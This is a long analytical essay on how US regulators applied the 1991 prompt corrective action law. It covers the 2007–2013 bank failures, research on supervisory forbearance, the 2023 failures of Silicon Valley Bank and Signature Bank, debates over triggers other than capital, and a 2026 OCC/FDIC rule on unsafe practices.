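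GAO had studied the same 61 banks in 1996 and concluded that the two agencies generally took the steps the law required. The disagreement is partly about what counts as action. Many restrictions on undercapitalized banks apply automatically, and regulators could write others into ordinary enforcement orders, so they may have acted even where they issued no directives. Both sides agreed that the agencies generally closed critically undercapitalized banks within 90 days, which was a change from the 1980s.

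GAO's 2007 review was also fairly positive. It covered 18 banks and thrifts on which regulators had used the law between 2001 and 2005. Fifteen recovered, merged or closed at no cost to the insurance fund. The other three cost the fund $99 million, including $93 million for Southern Pacific Bank. Southern Pacific had overstated its capital, so its reported capital never fell to the level at which regulators had to close it.

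It is hard to tell how much of this the law achieved, because at least 15 of the 18 banks were already under some kind of enforcement action before they became undercapitalized, and GAO did not examine how well those earlier actions worked. Some banks also lost capital too fast for escalating steps to matter. Rock Hill Bank and Trust went from well capitalized to critically undercapitalized between the end of March and the end of June 2002, and a buyer took it over about two months later.

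The most costly problem was inaccurate accounts. Inspectors general reviewed 14 failures with material losses in which regulators had used PCA, and judged that the regulators had used it appropriately in 12. In the other two, First National Bank of Keystone and Superior Bank, regulators were slow to discover that the reported capital was wrong. Examiners knew of problems at Superior in 1993, and the bank failed in 2001. At Keystone, the inspector general thought that a downgrade under section 38(g) could have restricted the bank about six months earlier. The benefit of earlier restrictions is doubtful, because Keystone deliberately violated the restrictions once regulators imposed them.

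Regulators rarely used the parts of the law that were meant for such cases. The Comptroller's office used the downgrade power twice between 1992 and 2005, and the other agencies never did. Together, the agencies used the law to dismiss managers seven times. They had not used section 39 by September 1996, and later they used it mostly for narrow matters such as preparing computers for the year 2000. They told GAO that they preferred other enforcement tools, which they could use while a bank still had plenty of capital. This may be true, but it also means that their early action was as discretionary as it had been before 1991.

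The good economy made this period a weak test of the law. The number of institutions that were undercapitalized or worse fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005. The law may have contributed, since large bank holding companies sold nearly $20 billion of new stock from 1991 through 1993, a third more than in the previous 15 years. But interest rates also fell, property markets recovered and the government paid to remove the insolvent thrifts. Benston and Kaufman, who had reason to claim success, wrote in 1998 that the new system had not yet faced a real test.

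Regulators had little reason to want the rule suspended when so few banks were weak. No insured bank or thrift failed from June 2004 through January 2007. Metropolitan Savings Bank in Pittsburgh failed on 2 February 2007, thirteen days before GAO published its review. More than 300 banks had failed by the middle of 2011, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011).

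## The 2007–2013 bank failures: did the law reduce forbearance?

The 1991 law met its first severe test when house prices fell in almost every American state after 2006. Balla, Prescott and Walter (2015), in *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, compared the 403 commercial banks that failed from 2007 to 2013 with the 998 that failed from 1986 to 1992, before the law took effect. Their results and those of other studies show that regulators generally closed banks before the reported capital was gone, as the law required. But the insurer still lost heavily on these banks, and regulators had usually known of the trouble for a year or more before the law forced them to act.

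### Closure while some capital was left

In the earlier crisis, the average failed bank had capital of about −1.5 percent of assets in the quarter before it failed, so it was already insolvent by its own accounts. In the later crisis the figure was about +1.5 percent, just under the 2 percent line for mandatory closure. Balla and colleagues conclude that supervisors faithfully carried out this part of the law.

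A shortage of money had been one of the main reasons for delay in the thrift crisis. This time, according to GAO, the deposit insurance fund fell from $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to a deficit of almost $21 billion at the end of 2009. Yet regulators closed 157 banks in 2010, more than in any year since the 1980s and early 1990s.

The timing of closures also suggests that supervisors were in control. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential examination records from 2000 to 2023. Of the 557 commercial banks that failed in those years, all but 28 failed on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers. Between 1865 and 1935, national banks failed about equally often on every working day, because in most cases depositors or owners decided when the bank closed.

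Federal officials told GAO that the law's fixed procedure had helped state regulators in particular. These regulators often came under heavy pressure to keep a local bank open, and few had closed one since the thrift crisis. FDIC staff said the 90-day limit gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which brought in higher bids. Officials have reason to speak well of a law they administer, but the capital figures support their account.

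The inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve reached a similar view in a joint evaluation in September 2011. They found that regulators had applied section 38 appropriately and closed critically undercapitalized banks promptly, but that losses were still large. Regulators had also made little use of section 39, which covers standards for loans and management, even where examiners had identified weaknesses in those areas.

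### Why timely closure was still expensive

GAO followed all 569 banks that fell into one of the three lower capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end, 270 had failed, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's problem list, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and 30 had recovered. All 270 failures cost the fund money, and the median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets.

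Another 25 banks failed without entering the lower categories, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the banks that went through the process cost the fund 1 to 3 percentage points less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This comparison is weak evidence about the law, because the 25 banks were subject to it too. Their reported capital held up until they failed, and GAO thought some of them had relied on unstable funding or held too few assets they could sell quickly. The comparison also leaves out every bank that raised capital in time to avoid failure. Still, Congress had meant the process to keep losses small, and the typical bank that failed after going through it cost the fund more than a quarter of the bank's assets.

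Balla and colleagues used a better benchmark, the bank failures before the law. The FDIC's total losses on failed banks were 13.8 percent of their assets (after subtracting book equity, the capital in their accounts) in 1986–92 and 23.8 percent in 2007–13. With each bank weighted equally, the average loss rose from 21.9 to 29.7 percent. In the later period, regulators closed banks with more capital left, but the FDIC lost a larger share of their assets.

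A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a bank reports assets of 100 and owes 98, so its capital is 2, and its regulator closes it that day. If the assets turn out to be worth 80, the FDIC must cover the remaining 18. Balla and colleagues estimate that during a crisis a failed bank's assets are typically worth 75 to 85 percent of their book value. The table shows the FDIC's loss per 100 of assets, which is 100 minus the reported capital minus what the assets are worth.

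| Reported capital at closure | Assets fetch 85 | Assets fetch 80 | Assets fetch 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 16.5 | 21.5 | 26.5 |
| 1.5 | 13.5 | 18.5 | 23.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 18 | 23 |
| 4 | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The calculation assumes that the FDIC covers everything the bank owes. It leaves out legal costs and what a buyer might pay for the branches and loyal depositors.

Closing banks when their reported capital is 1.5 percent of assets instead of −1.5 percent saves 3 percent of assets, a small part of a loss of about 20 percent. If the assets sell for 80 percent of their reported value, the regulator would have to close a bank reporting 20 percent capital to avoid any loss. Established small and mid-sized banks averaged about 11 percent at the end of 2006, before the crisis.

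On these assumptions, the losses imply that the assets of failed banks were worth about 87 cents per dollar of book value in the earlier crisis and about 75 cents in the later one. The gap between book value and actual value roughly doubled, which more than offset the gain from closing banks sooner.

Nobody has fully explained why the gap grew. Lending to property developers appears to explain little of it, even though these loans rose from 4 percent of assets in 1985 to 22 percent in 2006 at the banks that later failed. When Balla and colleagues applied their statistical model of the later crisis to banks with 1985 balance sheets, the predicted loss rose from 28.6 to 37.1 percent rather than falling. Differences in local unemployment and house prices also explained little.

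They suggest that weak demand for failed banks' assets may have played a part. Correia and colleagues report that the FDIC's auctions of failed banks attracted a third to half as many bidders in 2009–2011 as in 2012–2014, which fits this explanation. Another possibility is that banks were slower to admit their losses. Banks record interest that they have earned but not yet received, and managers have some freedom to keep counting it when a borrower is in trouble. In both crises, banks with more of this interest on their books were more likely to fail and cost the FDIC more when they did, although the effect on the cost was small.

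### Fewer failures than the recession would have caused

The law may have done more to prevent bank failures than to reduce their cost. In Balla and colleagues' sample of established small and mid-sized banks, 4.7 percent failed in 2007–13, compared with 5.7 percent in 1986–92, although the later recession was harsher. Their model predicts that 11.6 percent of the banks of 1985 would have failed in the conditions of 2007–13, and that only 1.4 percent of the banks of 2006 would have failed in those of 1986–92.

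The main difference was capital, which averaged about 8.5 percent of assets in 1985 and 11 percent in 2006. By one estimate, an extra 2.5 percentage points of capital at every bank in 1985 would have cut the failure rate from 5.7 to 3.6 percent. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold more capital than the thresholds require to avoid the mandatory steps. If so, part of the law's benefit came from banks that never became subject to those steps.

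How large a part the law played is unclear. The international capital standards known as Basel I, which took effect at about the same time as the 1991 law, also pushed banks to hold more capital. Public aid during the crisis, including the Troubled Asset Relief Program, probably saved some banks as well. Balla and colleagues say their estimates include these influences and cannot separate them.

### The largest banks

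The sample leaves out banks with more than $50 billion in assets, partly because public aid had kept some of them from failing. In 2008 the government agreed to absorb part of any losses on a set of Citibank's assets. It worked out similar protection for Bank of America in early 2009 but never put it into effect, and neither bank went into receivership.

GAO reports that regulators used emergency powers to help some large banks because they thought the banks' failure would cause heavy losses for creditors and undermine confidence in the banking system. Some officials and one industry group told GAO that a large bank short of capital was more likely than a small one to receive money or extra time.

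The aid arrived before any closure deadline applied to these banks, so officials could rescue them without breaking the rule. They did need to use the systemic risk exception, and they got the required approvals in the autumn of 2008. The exception made the decision visible and senior officials answerable for it. It did not make regulators treat large and small banks alike, and the closure figures for small banks are not evidence of how regulators would treat a very large one.

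### Warnings long before the trigger

Even at the small banks, the deadline applied only at the end of a long decline. Regulators keep watch lists of banks that show early signs of trouble. According to GAO, of 252 banks that failed between January 2008 and September 2010, 82.5 percent had been on such a list in the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days.

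Examiners' ratings also predicted failure well in the short run. Correia and colleagues found that 87 percent of failing banks had one of the two worst CAMELS ratings, 4 or 5, in their last year, compared with 3 percent of all banks at any given time. A test based on the ratings alone could identify about 75 percent of the banks that would fail within a year while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 percent of the others.

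Enforcement came much later than the warnings. GAO looked at 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009. At half of them, regulators took their first enforcement action, formal or informal, 180 days or less before the failure. At 28 percent, they first acted in the last 90 days before the failure.

In one of GAO's case studies, a bank went on a watch list at the end of 2007. In December 2008, its overall rating dropped from 2 to 4 and it joined the FDIC's problem list. Regulators took their first enforcement action at the end of June 2009, eighteen months after the first warning. The bank became undercapitalized three months later and eventually failed.

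GAO noted that it had found much the same thing in its 1991 study. Regulators acted faster as the crisis went on. The share of failed banks with no enforcement action until their last 180 days fell from 50 percent to 22 percent for banks that failed after June 2009. This improvement came more from experience than from the law, since section 38 had not changed.

The mandatory steps often began too late to correct much. Nearly half of the 270 banks spent two quarters or less in the lower capital categories before failing. Regulators told GAO that the process was not designed for such a sudden decline. Of the 270 banks, 108 were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when they first entered PCA, so the milder steps for undercapitalized banks had no chance to work. At the end of September 2010, the FDIC had 860 banks on its problem list, but only 172 banks were undercapitalized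 or worse. For most of the others, regulators still had discretion over how to respond.

Correia and colleagues report that only about 25 percent of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 were subject to PCA beforehand, while GAO's figure is 92 percent (270 of 295). The two figures measure different things. GAO counted banks whose capital had fallen into the lower categories, while Correia and colleagues counted the PCA enforcement actions that federal agencies had published.

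An appendix to the New York Fed's edition of the paper confirms this. Within a quarter of failure, 90 percent of failing banks were undercapitalized, close to the share GAO found, and 58 percent were critically undercapitalized. Both shares were much lower a year before failure, and the appendix suggests that many banks reached the thresholds too late for regulators to complete a formal action.

As in the 1990s, regulators mostly relied on the automatic restrictions and on other enforcement tools, so the 25 percent does not mean that they ignored the law at three-quarters of failing banks. At least 80 percent of the failing banks received some kind of public enforcement action from a federal agency, compared with about 35 percent of the banks that survived.

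Some of the waiting was also reasonable. A bank with the worst rating, 5, had about a 30 percent chance of failing within three years, and a bank rated 4 had about a 6 percent chance. A regulator who closed every bank rated 5 would have closed more than two that survived for each one that failed, although some of the survivors may have recovered because supervisors intervened.

### A natural experiment with examiners

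Watch lists and late orders show that regulators waited, but not how much harm the delay did. Regulators act soonest against the banks in the worst condition, so simply comparing banks by how early regulators acted would make prompt action look harmful. A fair test needs similar banks with different supervisors, and these exist because federal and state agencies divide the work of supervision.

State regulators share supervision of state-chartered banks with the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. To spare healthy banks from double examinations, federal and state examiners usually alternate, with one examination every 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks and found that federal examiners were systematically tougher.

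Correia and colleagues used this rotation to study the crisis. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the rotation determined which examiners would visit a small bank next. If state examiners had made the last visit, federal examiners were due, and the bank had a strict examination just as the crisis became severe. If federal examiners had made the last visit, state examiners would probably come next, and the bank might not have a federal examination until 2010.

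The order in which federal and state regulators take turns should have nothing to do with a bank's health. At the end of 2007, banks expecting a federal visit and those expecting a state visit had the same average rating, 1.58, and nearly identical capital, earnings and bad loans. The main sample has about 3,600 banks with less than $10 billion in assets and pre-crisis ratings good enough to qualify for the rotation.

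The study counts a bank as strictly supervised if federal examiners led at least one examination in the 18 months after Lehman's collapse, and it uses the rotation to predict which banks those were. One early visit had lasting effects because examiners were short of time during the crisis and kept going back to the banks they had already marked as troubled. The table gives the estimated effects through the end of 2013.

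| | Sample average | Effect of strict supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 3 or worse | 21% | 9.5 points higher |
| Any public enforcement action | 18% | 5.7 points higher |
| Published PCA action | 1.8% | 1.1 points higher |
| Failure | 3.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Time from Lehman's collapse to failure | 962 days | 432 days shorter |
| FDIC's loss on a failed bank | 22% of assets | 9.2 points lower |
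| Growth in lending since mid-2008 | 14% | 5.8 points lower |

Strict supervision raised the chance of failure by almost as much as the average failure rate. In the years after Lehman, banks usually failed because a supervisor decided to close them, so the estimate means that lenient supervisors left banks open that strict ones would have closed. The effect was about twice as large (4.3 percentage points against 2.1) at banks in areas where house prices had fallen furthest and hidden losses were most likely.

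This is the best evidence that forbearance survived the 1991 law. The same law applied to every bank in the sample, and the banks were alike when the crisis began, but whether and when they closed depended on which agency's examiners arrived first.

### What strictness saved and what it cost

According to the paper's introduction, failures under strict supervision cost the insurer "around 9%" less relative to assets, meaning 9.2 percentage points. The average loss was 22 percent of assets, so the saving is about two-fifths of the usual loss. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 116 failures. It is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the 5 percent level, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly no saving to 19 points.

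Cole and White argued in *When Time Is Not on Our Side* (2017) that regulators had raised the FDIC's costs by closing insolvent banks too late. Correia and colleagues present their own result as causal support for this argument. They calculate that earlier closure could account for up to about a third of the saving (3.2 of the 9.2 points).

The appendix table behind this calculation suggests the opposite. Among the 116 failed banks, those that failed later cost the FDIC slightly less relative to their assets. Holding the date of failure constant in the regression increases the estimated saving from strict supervision from 9.2 to about 12 points. These figures imply that closing banks 432 days sooner raised the cost by about 3 points, but that other effects of strict supervision more than offset the increase.

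This does not show that delay is cheap, because early failures may have cost more for other reasons. The worst banks probably failed first, and buyers were scarce in 2009 and 2010. Once the regression also controls for the year of failure, the link between timing and cost is too weak to measure. Still, the paper supports Cole and White's argument less clearly than its text suggests.

The other explanations for the saving have more to do with what happened before closure. Strictly supervised banks paid out less in dividends, by an amount equal to 1.4 percent of their assets before the crisis, which left more money to absorb losses. Their accounts were probably more accurate, which makes a bank easier to sell. Strict supervisors may also have closed healthier banks, which would lower the cost per failure without saving the insurer anything overall.

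The saving is also measured per failure, and strict supervision caused more failures. If 1,000 banks had strict supervisors, another 1,000 had lenient ones, and every bank had assets of 100, the estimates imply about 50 failures in the strict group, with an average loss of about 20, and 18 in the lenient group, with an average loss of about 29. The insurer would lose about 1,000 on the strict group and about 520 on the lenient group.

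This comparison is rough, because banks differ in size and some of the lenient group may have failed after 2013. Still, the evidence does not show that strictness lowered the insurer's total cost. Some of the banks that lenient supervisors spared seem to have survived, as Kocherlakota and Shim's model would predict after a rare shock. Those supervisors could not have known in 2009 that property markets would recover in time.

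Strict supervision also reduced lending. By the end of 2013, lending at strictly supervised banks had grown 5.8 percentage points less than at the others, and the strictly supervised banks had cut back on branches and staff. Some of the reduction in lending may have been healthy, because strict examiners discourage weak banks from lending more to borrowers who cannot repay, which banks sometimes do to avoid recording a loss. But lending to businesses also fell, and business loans had lower default rates than property loans in this crisis. Correia and colleagues therefore think that some sound borrowers lost credit too.

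The gap in lending had disappeared by 2018. Even a temporary loss of credit can do harm in a recession, when firms have few other places to borrow, and the paper does not weigh that harm against the benefits. It concludes that its results cannot show whether American supervision as a whole is too strict or too lenient. Nearly all the evidence comes from small banks that had made bad loans, so it may not apply to large banks or to other kinds of trouble.

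### Examiners and the capital figures

Strict examiners changed what banks reported. Banks file financial statements every quarter and can correct them later, which they do much more often in the month of an examination and just after it. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of revising its capital downward, compared with 7 percent for all banks.

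In the five years before failure, the typical failing bank's capital fell by about 9 percentage points of assets. About 4 of those points came from corrections to figures the bank had already submitted.

The natural experiment is evidence that examiners caused some of the corrections. Strictly supervised banks were more likely to lower their reported income and capital and to set aside more for bad loans. They had also kept more money by paying smaller dividends, so their true capital should have been higher than that of the other banks. Yet they reported less capital, by about 0.3 percent of assets, most likely because the leniently supervised banks were overstating theirs.

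Misreported capital matters most near 2 percent, the threshold for the critical category. Correia and colleagues looked at banks with capital below 4 percent that later corrected their reports. Many of these banks had originally reported capital just above 2 percent, and a noticeable share fell below it after the correction. Some managers had apparently used their freedom in valuing loans to stay out of the critical category until an on-site examination stopped them.

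According to the abstract of a later revision of the paper, supervisors close banks on the basis of "hard information about book equity", but supervision partly produces that information. The 1991 law requires written reasons for keeping a bank open only once it is critically undercapitalized, which is too late to address this problem. An examiner who accepts a bank's optimistic view of its loans does not have to give reasons, even though that decision may keep the bank open for another year.

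The leniency that remained after 1991 was hard to see, unlike the thrift regulators' loose accounting rules of the early 1980s, because it consisted of judgments about individual loans. An examiner who deliberately overlooks a bad loan produces the same figures as one who honestly misses it. The gap between federal and state examiners could come from deliberate leniency or honest error, and an inspector general who reviews a failure afterwards may not be able to tell which occurred.

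Raising the closure threshold would help only a little. In the earlier table, closing banks at 4 percent capital instead of 2 percent would save the insurer 2 per 100 of assets, but managers and examiners would still have the same room for judgment about what the assets were worth. In the natural experiment, the threshold stayed the same and the main difference was that a stricter examiner came sooner, which was enough to bring closure forward by more than a year.

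## Silicon Valley Bank and the dispute over earlier triggers

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Santa Clara, California, lender to technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 with reported capital far above the levels at which the 1991 law requires regulators to act. At the end of 2022, its parent company had common equity of 12 percent of risk-weighted assets, according to GAO. That was above the average for companies of its size and almost twice the 6.5 percent that a bank needs for the law's top category. Examiners had been writing to the bank about its weaknesses since 2018 and could have done more, but no rule required them to.

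SVB's assets grew by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021, while the median growth at 19 comparable banks was 33 percent. Much of the new money was in accounts above the FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit, and customers with uninsured money tend to leave quickly when they are worried. SVB took much the same risk as the thrifts had forty years earlier by investing in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose.

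A hypothetical example shows how such a bank can report strong capital. Suppose it has assets of 100, half in loans and half in government bonds, and owes 92, so its capital is 8. The rules treat the bonds as safe and give them no weight, so risk-weighted assets are 50 and the capital ratio is 16 percent. If the bonds then lose 14 percent of their value, the owners' real stake falls from 8 to 1. The reported ratio can stay at 16 percent as long as the bank holds the bonds. If depositors leave in large numbers, the bank has to sell them, and the loss appears in its accounts.

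Benston and Kaufman had criticised this weakness in book values. At market values, the bank in the example would be below the line for mandatory closure. SVB's failure is therefore an argument partly for measuring capital better and only partly for adding other kinds of triggers.

### Five years of supervisory concerns

A supervisory concern is a written demand by examiners that a bank fix a problem, short of a formal enforcement order. The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, issues ordinary concerns and urgent ones that need immediate attention. GAO counted the concerns SVB received.

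| Concerns issued to SVB | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 14 | 9 | 19 | 15 | 1 |
| Urgent | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| About liquidity or risk management | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

In 2021 examiners found "foundational shortcomings" in how SVB tested whether it could survive a loss of deposits. The bank also failed its own stress tests and had no workable plan for raising cash in an emergency. It still kept a satisfactory rating until June 2022, when the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco downgraded it. Work on an enforcement action began that August, according to GAO's 2023 testimony to Congress, or that July, according to GAO's later reports. The Reserve Bank had not finished when SVB failed in March 2023.

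Finishing the informal action might not have changed much, because courts generally cannot enforce one. The delay was not unusual either. GAO found that another large institution, which the Federal Reserve downgraded in June 2022, did not receive an informal action until April 2023. The Federal Reserve aims to prepare routine actions within 50 days but has no deadline for complex ones. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, aims to present a proposed action within 180 days of starting the examination work behind it. If the Federal Reserve had applied a 180-day limit, SVB would have faced an action by December, even counting from its June downgrade.

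Federal Reserve examiners have a list of ten factors to consider when deciding whether to escalate. One is the number of open concerns, but the list sets no threshold for it. SVB had three times as many open concerns as the average bank in its supervisory group. Its examiners generally told GAO that the procedures were clear and easy to apply, which is probably true because the procedures allow almost any decision.

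Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its review of the failure, which was published seven weeks later (Federal Reserve, 2023). He concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable SVB became as it grew, and that they did too little about the weaknesses they found. KQED reported that he also blamed a shift towards less assertive supervision and rule changes in 2019 that spared all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny. Barr had replaced the official who oversaw those changes, so he had some reason to stress them. But if the culture of supervision was at fault, that strengthens the case for a mandatory trigger, which would apply whatever the culture.

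### Signature Bank

Signature Bank in New York failed two days after SVB. It had $110 billion in assets and common equity of 10 percent. Its main federal supervisor was the FDIC, so the Federal Reserve's habits cannot explain both failures.

In 2018 FDIC examiners asked Signature to improve its liquidity stress tests and its plan for emergency funding. Those requests were still open when the bank failed. Examiners lowered its liquidity rating from 2 to 3 in the 2019 examination cycle and made 18 recommendations on liquidity that year. The FDIC did not take enforcement action until the day before the failure, according to GAO.

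In 2022 an analyst at FDIC headquarters recommended a further downgrade for Signature Bank, according to bankregblog's reading of the agency's report on the failure. The FDIC also gave Signature extra time to answer findings dating back as far as 2021, and the bank failed before it responded. An independent review concluded that examiners had missed several opportunities to downgrade their rating of the bank's management and escalate, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Third-party review finds faults in FDIC supervision of Signature Bank* (2023).

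The FDIC named a run on deposits as the primary cause of Signature Bank's failure and poor management as the root cause, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *FDIC Signature Bank Report Summary* (2023). Market-value accounting would probably have helped less at Signature than at SVB, because Signature's examiners worried mainly about management and access to cash.

### The rescue and its cost

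Regulators closed SVB on a Friday. By Sunday the Treasury secretary had approved the systemic risk exception, despite the demanding procedure Congress set for it in 1991. The exception let the FDIC protect all depositors at SVB and Signature Bank, including the uninsured.

That March, the FDIC estimated that SVB's failure would cost the deposit insurance fund $20 billion and Signature's $2.5 billion. In November 2024, GAO reported an estimated net loss of only $3.2 billion for the two together. The lower figure is probably what remains after the special charge that banks must pay when the FDIC uses the exception. If so, the failures were still expensive, and other banks paid most of the cost.

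### The case for triggers other than capital

GAO proposed earlier tripwires in 1991 and, twenty years later, tested whether they would have worked in the crisis that had just passed. It built a statistical model to forecast bank failures one to two years ahead, using financial ratios that had predicted failures in earlier periods. Besides capital and earnings, the model used bad loans, holdings of securities that a bank can sell quickly, and reliance on large certificates of deposit, a funding source that can disappear quickly.

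A typical bank in the model had a 2.8 percent chance of failing within a year. The last column of the table shows how that chance changes when a measure rises by one standard deviation, a common unit for how much banks differ.

| Measure | Early 2006: banks that later failed / healthy banks | Mid-2009: failed / healthy | Chance of failure after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans, % of assets | 0.7 / 0.5 | 11.3 / 3.0 | 7.8% |
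| Securities, % of liabilities | 15.1 / 23.4 | 9.9 / 20.0 | 2.3% |
| Concentration of lending | not given | not given | 3.7% |

The gap in bad loans was small in early 2006. By the end of 2007 it was clear, with bad loans at 3.2 percent of assets in one group and 1.0 percent in the other. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010.

GAO developed its own concentration measure, an index based on how a bank divides its lending among sectors such as housing, consumer loans and commercial property. A common index of this type adds the squares of the shares, so a bank with all its loans in one sector scores 1 and a bank with loans split equally among ten sectors scores 0.1. On average, failed banks had 59 percent of their loans in commercial property, 21 percent in housing and 12 percent in business loans, compared with 39, 32 and 14 percent at healthy banks. With the small remaining sectors included,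 the first mix would score about 0.41 and the second about 0.28. GAO preferred an index to a simple limit on commercial property because the next crisis might start in another sector.

The model also identified the banks that failed without ever falling into the law's lower capital categories. In early 2008, it estimated their average chance of failing within a year at about 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

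Examiners' ratings gave warning too. Of 292 failed banks, 76 percent had received a rating of about 3 on at least one component, such as management or asset quality. The median time from that rating to failure was 459 days. The overall rating would have been a worse trigger, because 65 percent of the banks went straight past 3 in a single quarter, for example from 2 to 4.

Most of the failed banks had also been on watch lists, so regulators did not lack information. GAO argued that the law should require them to act on it. In a survey of 29 researchers, regulators and industry representatives, 18 thought an additional trigger would make prompt corrective action more effective, and 26 of 28 expected a trigger based on asset quality to help.

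GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers tied to specific unsafe practices. The agencies set up a working group but decided not to ask Congress for such triggers. Federal Reserve officials later admitted to GAO that they had not carefully considered the advantages and disadvantages. In March 2024 GAO suggested that Congress require regulators to act based on measures such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. It also asked the Federal Reserve to put measurable criteria into its own procedures.

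Triggers in law would also give supervisors firmer legal ground. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, studied the 2023 failures and found that some authorities have great difficulty acting against a bank that meets its required ratios, because the bank may challenge them in court. GAO saw a similar weakness at the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's standards on governance and risk management for banks like SVB were only guidance, and since 2021 its own rules have barred enforcement actions for breaches of guidance. The OCC had made its standards for large banks enforceable in 2014. Federal Reserve officials replied that they could already act against any unsafe practice, a power they had throughout SVB's decline.

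### The rule the Federal Reserve never finished

Congress had already ordered something close to what GAO wanted. Section 166 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law passed after the financial crisis, required the Federal Reserve to write an early remediation rule for large bank holding companies by January 2012. Under the rule, the Federal Reserve would have to step in early, based on forward-looking measures as well as capital. It proposed a version that January but never adopted it. Some of the proposed triggers came from financial markets, such as the price of insurance against a company's default and the swings that investors expected in its shares.

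Officials gave GAO several reasons. Commenters had warned of overlap with other rules, and the Federal Reserve believed that its requirements on capital planning and liquidity already served much of the same purpose. Officials also feared that a liquidity trigger would backfire. Large banks must hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals, but a bank that expects punishment for falling below that minimum may hoard the assets in an emergency instead of using them as intended. Market triggers have a different problem, because traders who know that a certain price will set off official action may try to move it.

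These are good objections to particular triggers, but they are weaker reasons for having no rule after more than a decade, since Congress had let the Federal Reserve choose the measures. The agencies had been just as reluctant to limit their own discretion after 1991. A legislature that asks a regulator to write a rule restricting itself should probably expect the rule to be weak or late.

### False alarms and the wrong triggers

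Any threshold will miss some failing banks and restrict some that were in no danger. Making it easier to cross catches more failing banks, but it also restricts more safe ones and leads healthy banks to spend money to stay clear of it. Suppose regulators had to act against every bank that a model like GAO's gives a 20 percent chance of failing within a year. If the model is accurate, four out of five of those banks would survive the year anyway.

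The risk of false alarms is a strong argument against severe early steps but a much weaker one against mild steps, such as a deadline for a plan or a temporary limit on growth. Closing five banks to catch one failure would be absurd, but stopping all five from growing for a few months might be reasonable.

It is harder to know in advance which facts to measure. In the 1990s, regulators tried to add concentrated lending to their capital rules but gave up because they could not find a reliable measure. FDIC officials told GAO that the factors behind past crises might not matter in future ones, and that the public might see some triggers as restrictions on lending.

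SVB's failure supports the FDIC's point more than it supports GAO's proposal. GAO's 2011 model counted securities as a strength because banks can sell them quickly to repay depositors. SVB had invested its deposits in securities, and falling prices made them dangerous to sell. Bad loans, the trigger that the surveyed experts liked best, were not its problem either. A rule based on the lessons of 2008 might well have rated SVB among the safer banks.

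A trigger based on unfixed supervisory concerns avoids this difficulty, because regulators don't have to predict what kind of problem will matter. The FDIC adopted a mild version in August 2023. When a serious concern was still open after one examination cycle, examiners had to consider an enforcement action or explain in writing to their regional managers why they were not recommending one. According to GAO, this rule would have made the FDIC consider escalation at Signature as early as 2019. FDIC officials planned to go further and expect escalation in such cases.

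Even this trigger could be too sensitive. GAO examined 6,775 concerns that the OCC issued from January 2018 through May 2023 and estimated that 72 percent closed within two years. A rule that required an enforcement action for every concern still open after two years would have covered about 1,900 concerns at the OCC alone. Many of these were about technology or affected a whole bank, and such problems take a long time to fix. Examiners who knew that an open concern had to lead to an enforcement action might also write fewer concerns or close them too soon.

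The Federal Reserve's main objection was that specific criteria would leave examiners little room for judgement when new risks appear. GAO replied by citing a Bank for International Settlements report that recommended rules as a minimum, with judgement covering whatever the rules miss. The FDIC's requirement to escalate or explain comes close to that approach. Its weak point in 2024 was that the agency had no central system for tracking its supervisory recommendations, so headquarters could not easily check whether examiners were following the new policy.

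### The August 2026 rule

Congress had not acted on GAO's proposal as of February 2026, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. On 7 August 2026 Federal Reserve staff told GAO that they were still evaluating their escalation procedures. Later that month the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule that makes escalation harder. It appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 September and took effect on 2 November.

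The rule defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the main ground on which regulators can issue orders against a bank that has not broken a specific law. It also sets a standard for supervisory concerns, which the two agencies call "matters requiring attention".

| | Unsafe or unsound practice | Supervisory concern |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation | The same |
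| Harm | Likely to do material harm to the bank's finances or pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund | Could reasonably be expected to do so, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions |
| Harm already done | Material harm to the bank's finances is enough | The same |
| Violations of banking law | A separate ground for orders, which the rule does not change | Also a ground for a concern |

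Some courts had relied on a description a federal official gave Congress in 1966, which covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. The new definition requires that harm be likely. Commenters suggested figures such as 51 percent, but the agencies declined to say how likely because they thought a number would give a false sense of precision. They also set no period within which the harm must be expected.

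A bank must still correct a supervisory concern, but the agencies state that failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. Even if a bank ignores a concern for years, regulators who want to issue an order for an unsafe or unsound practice must show that the underlying problem meets the higher standard.

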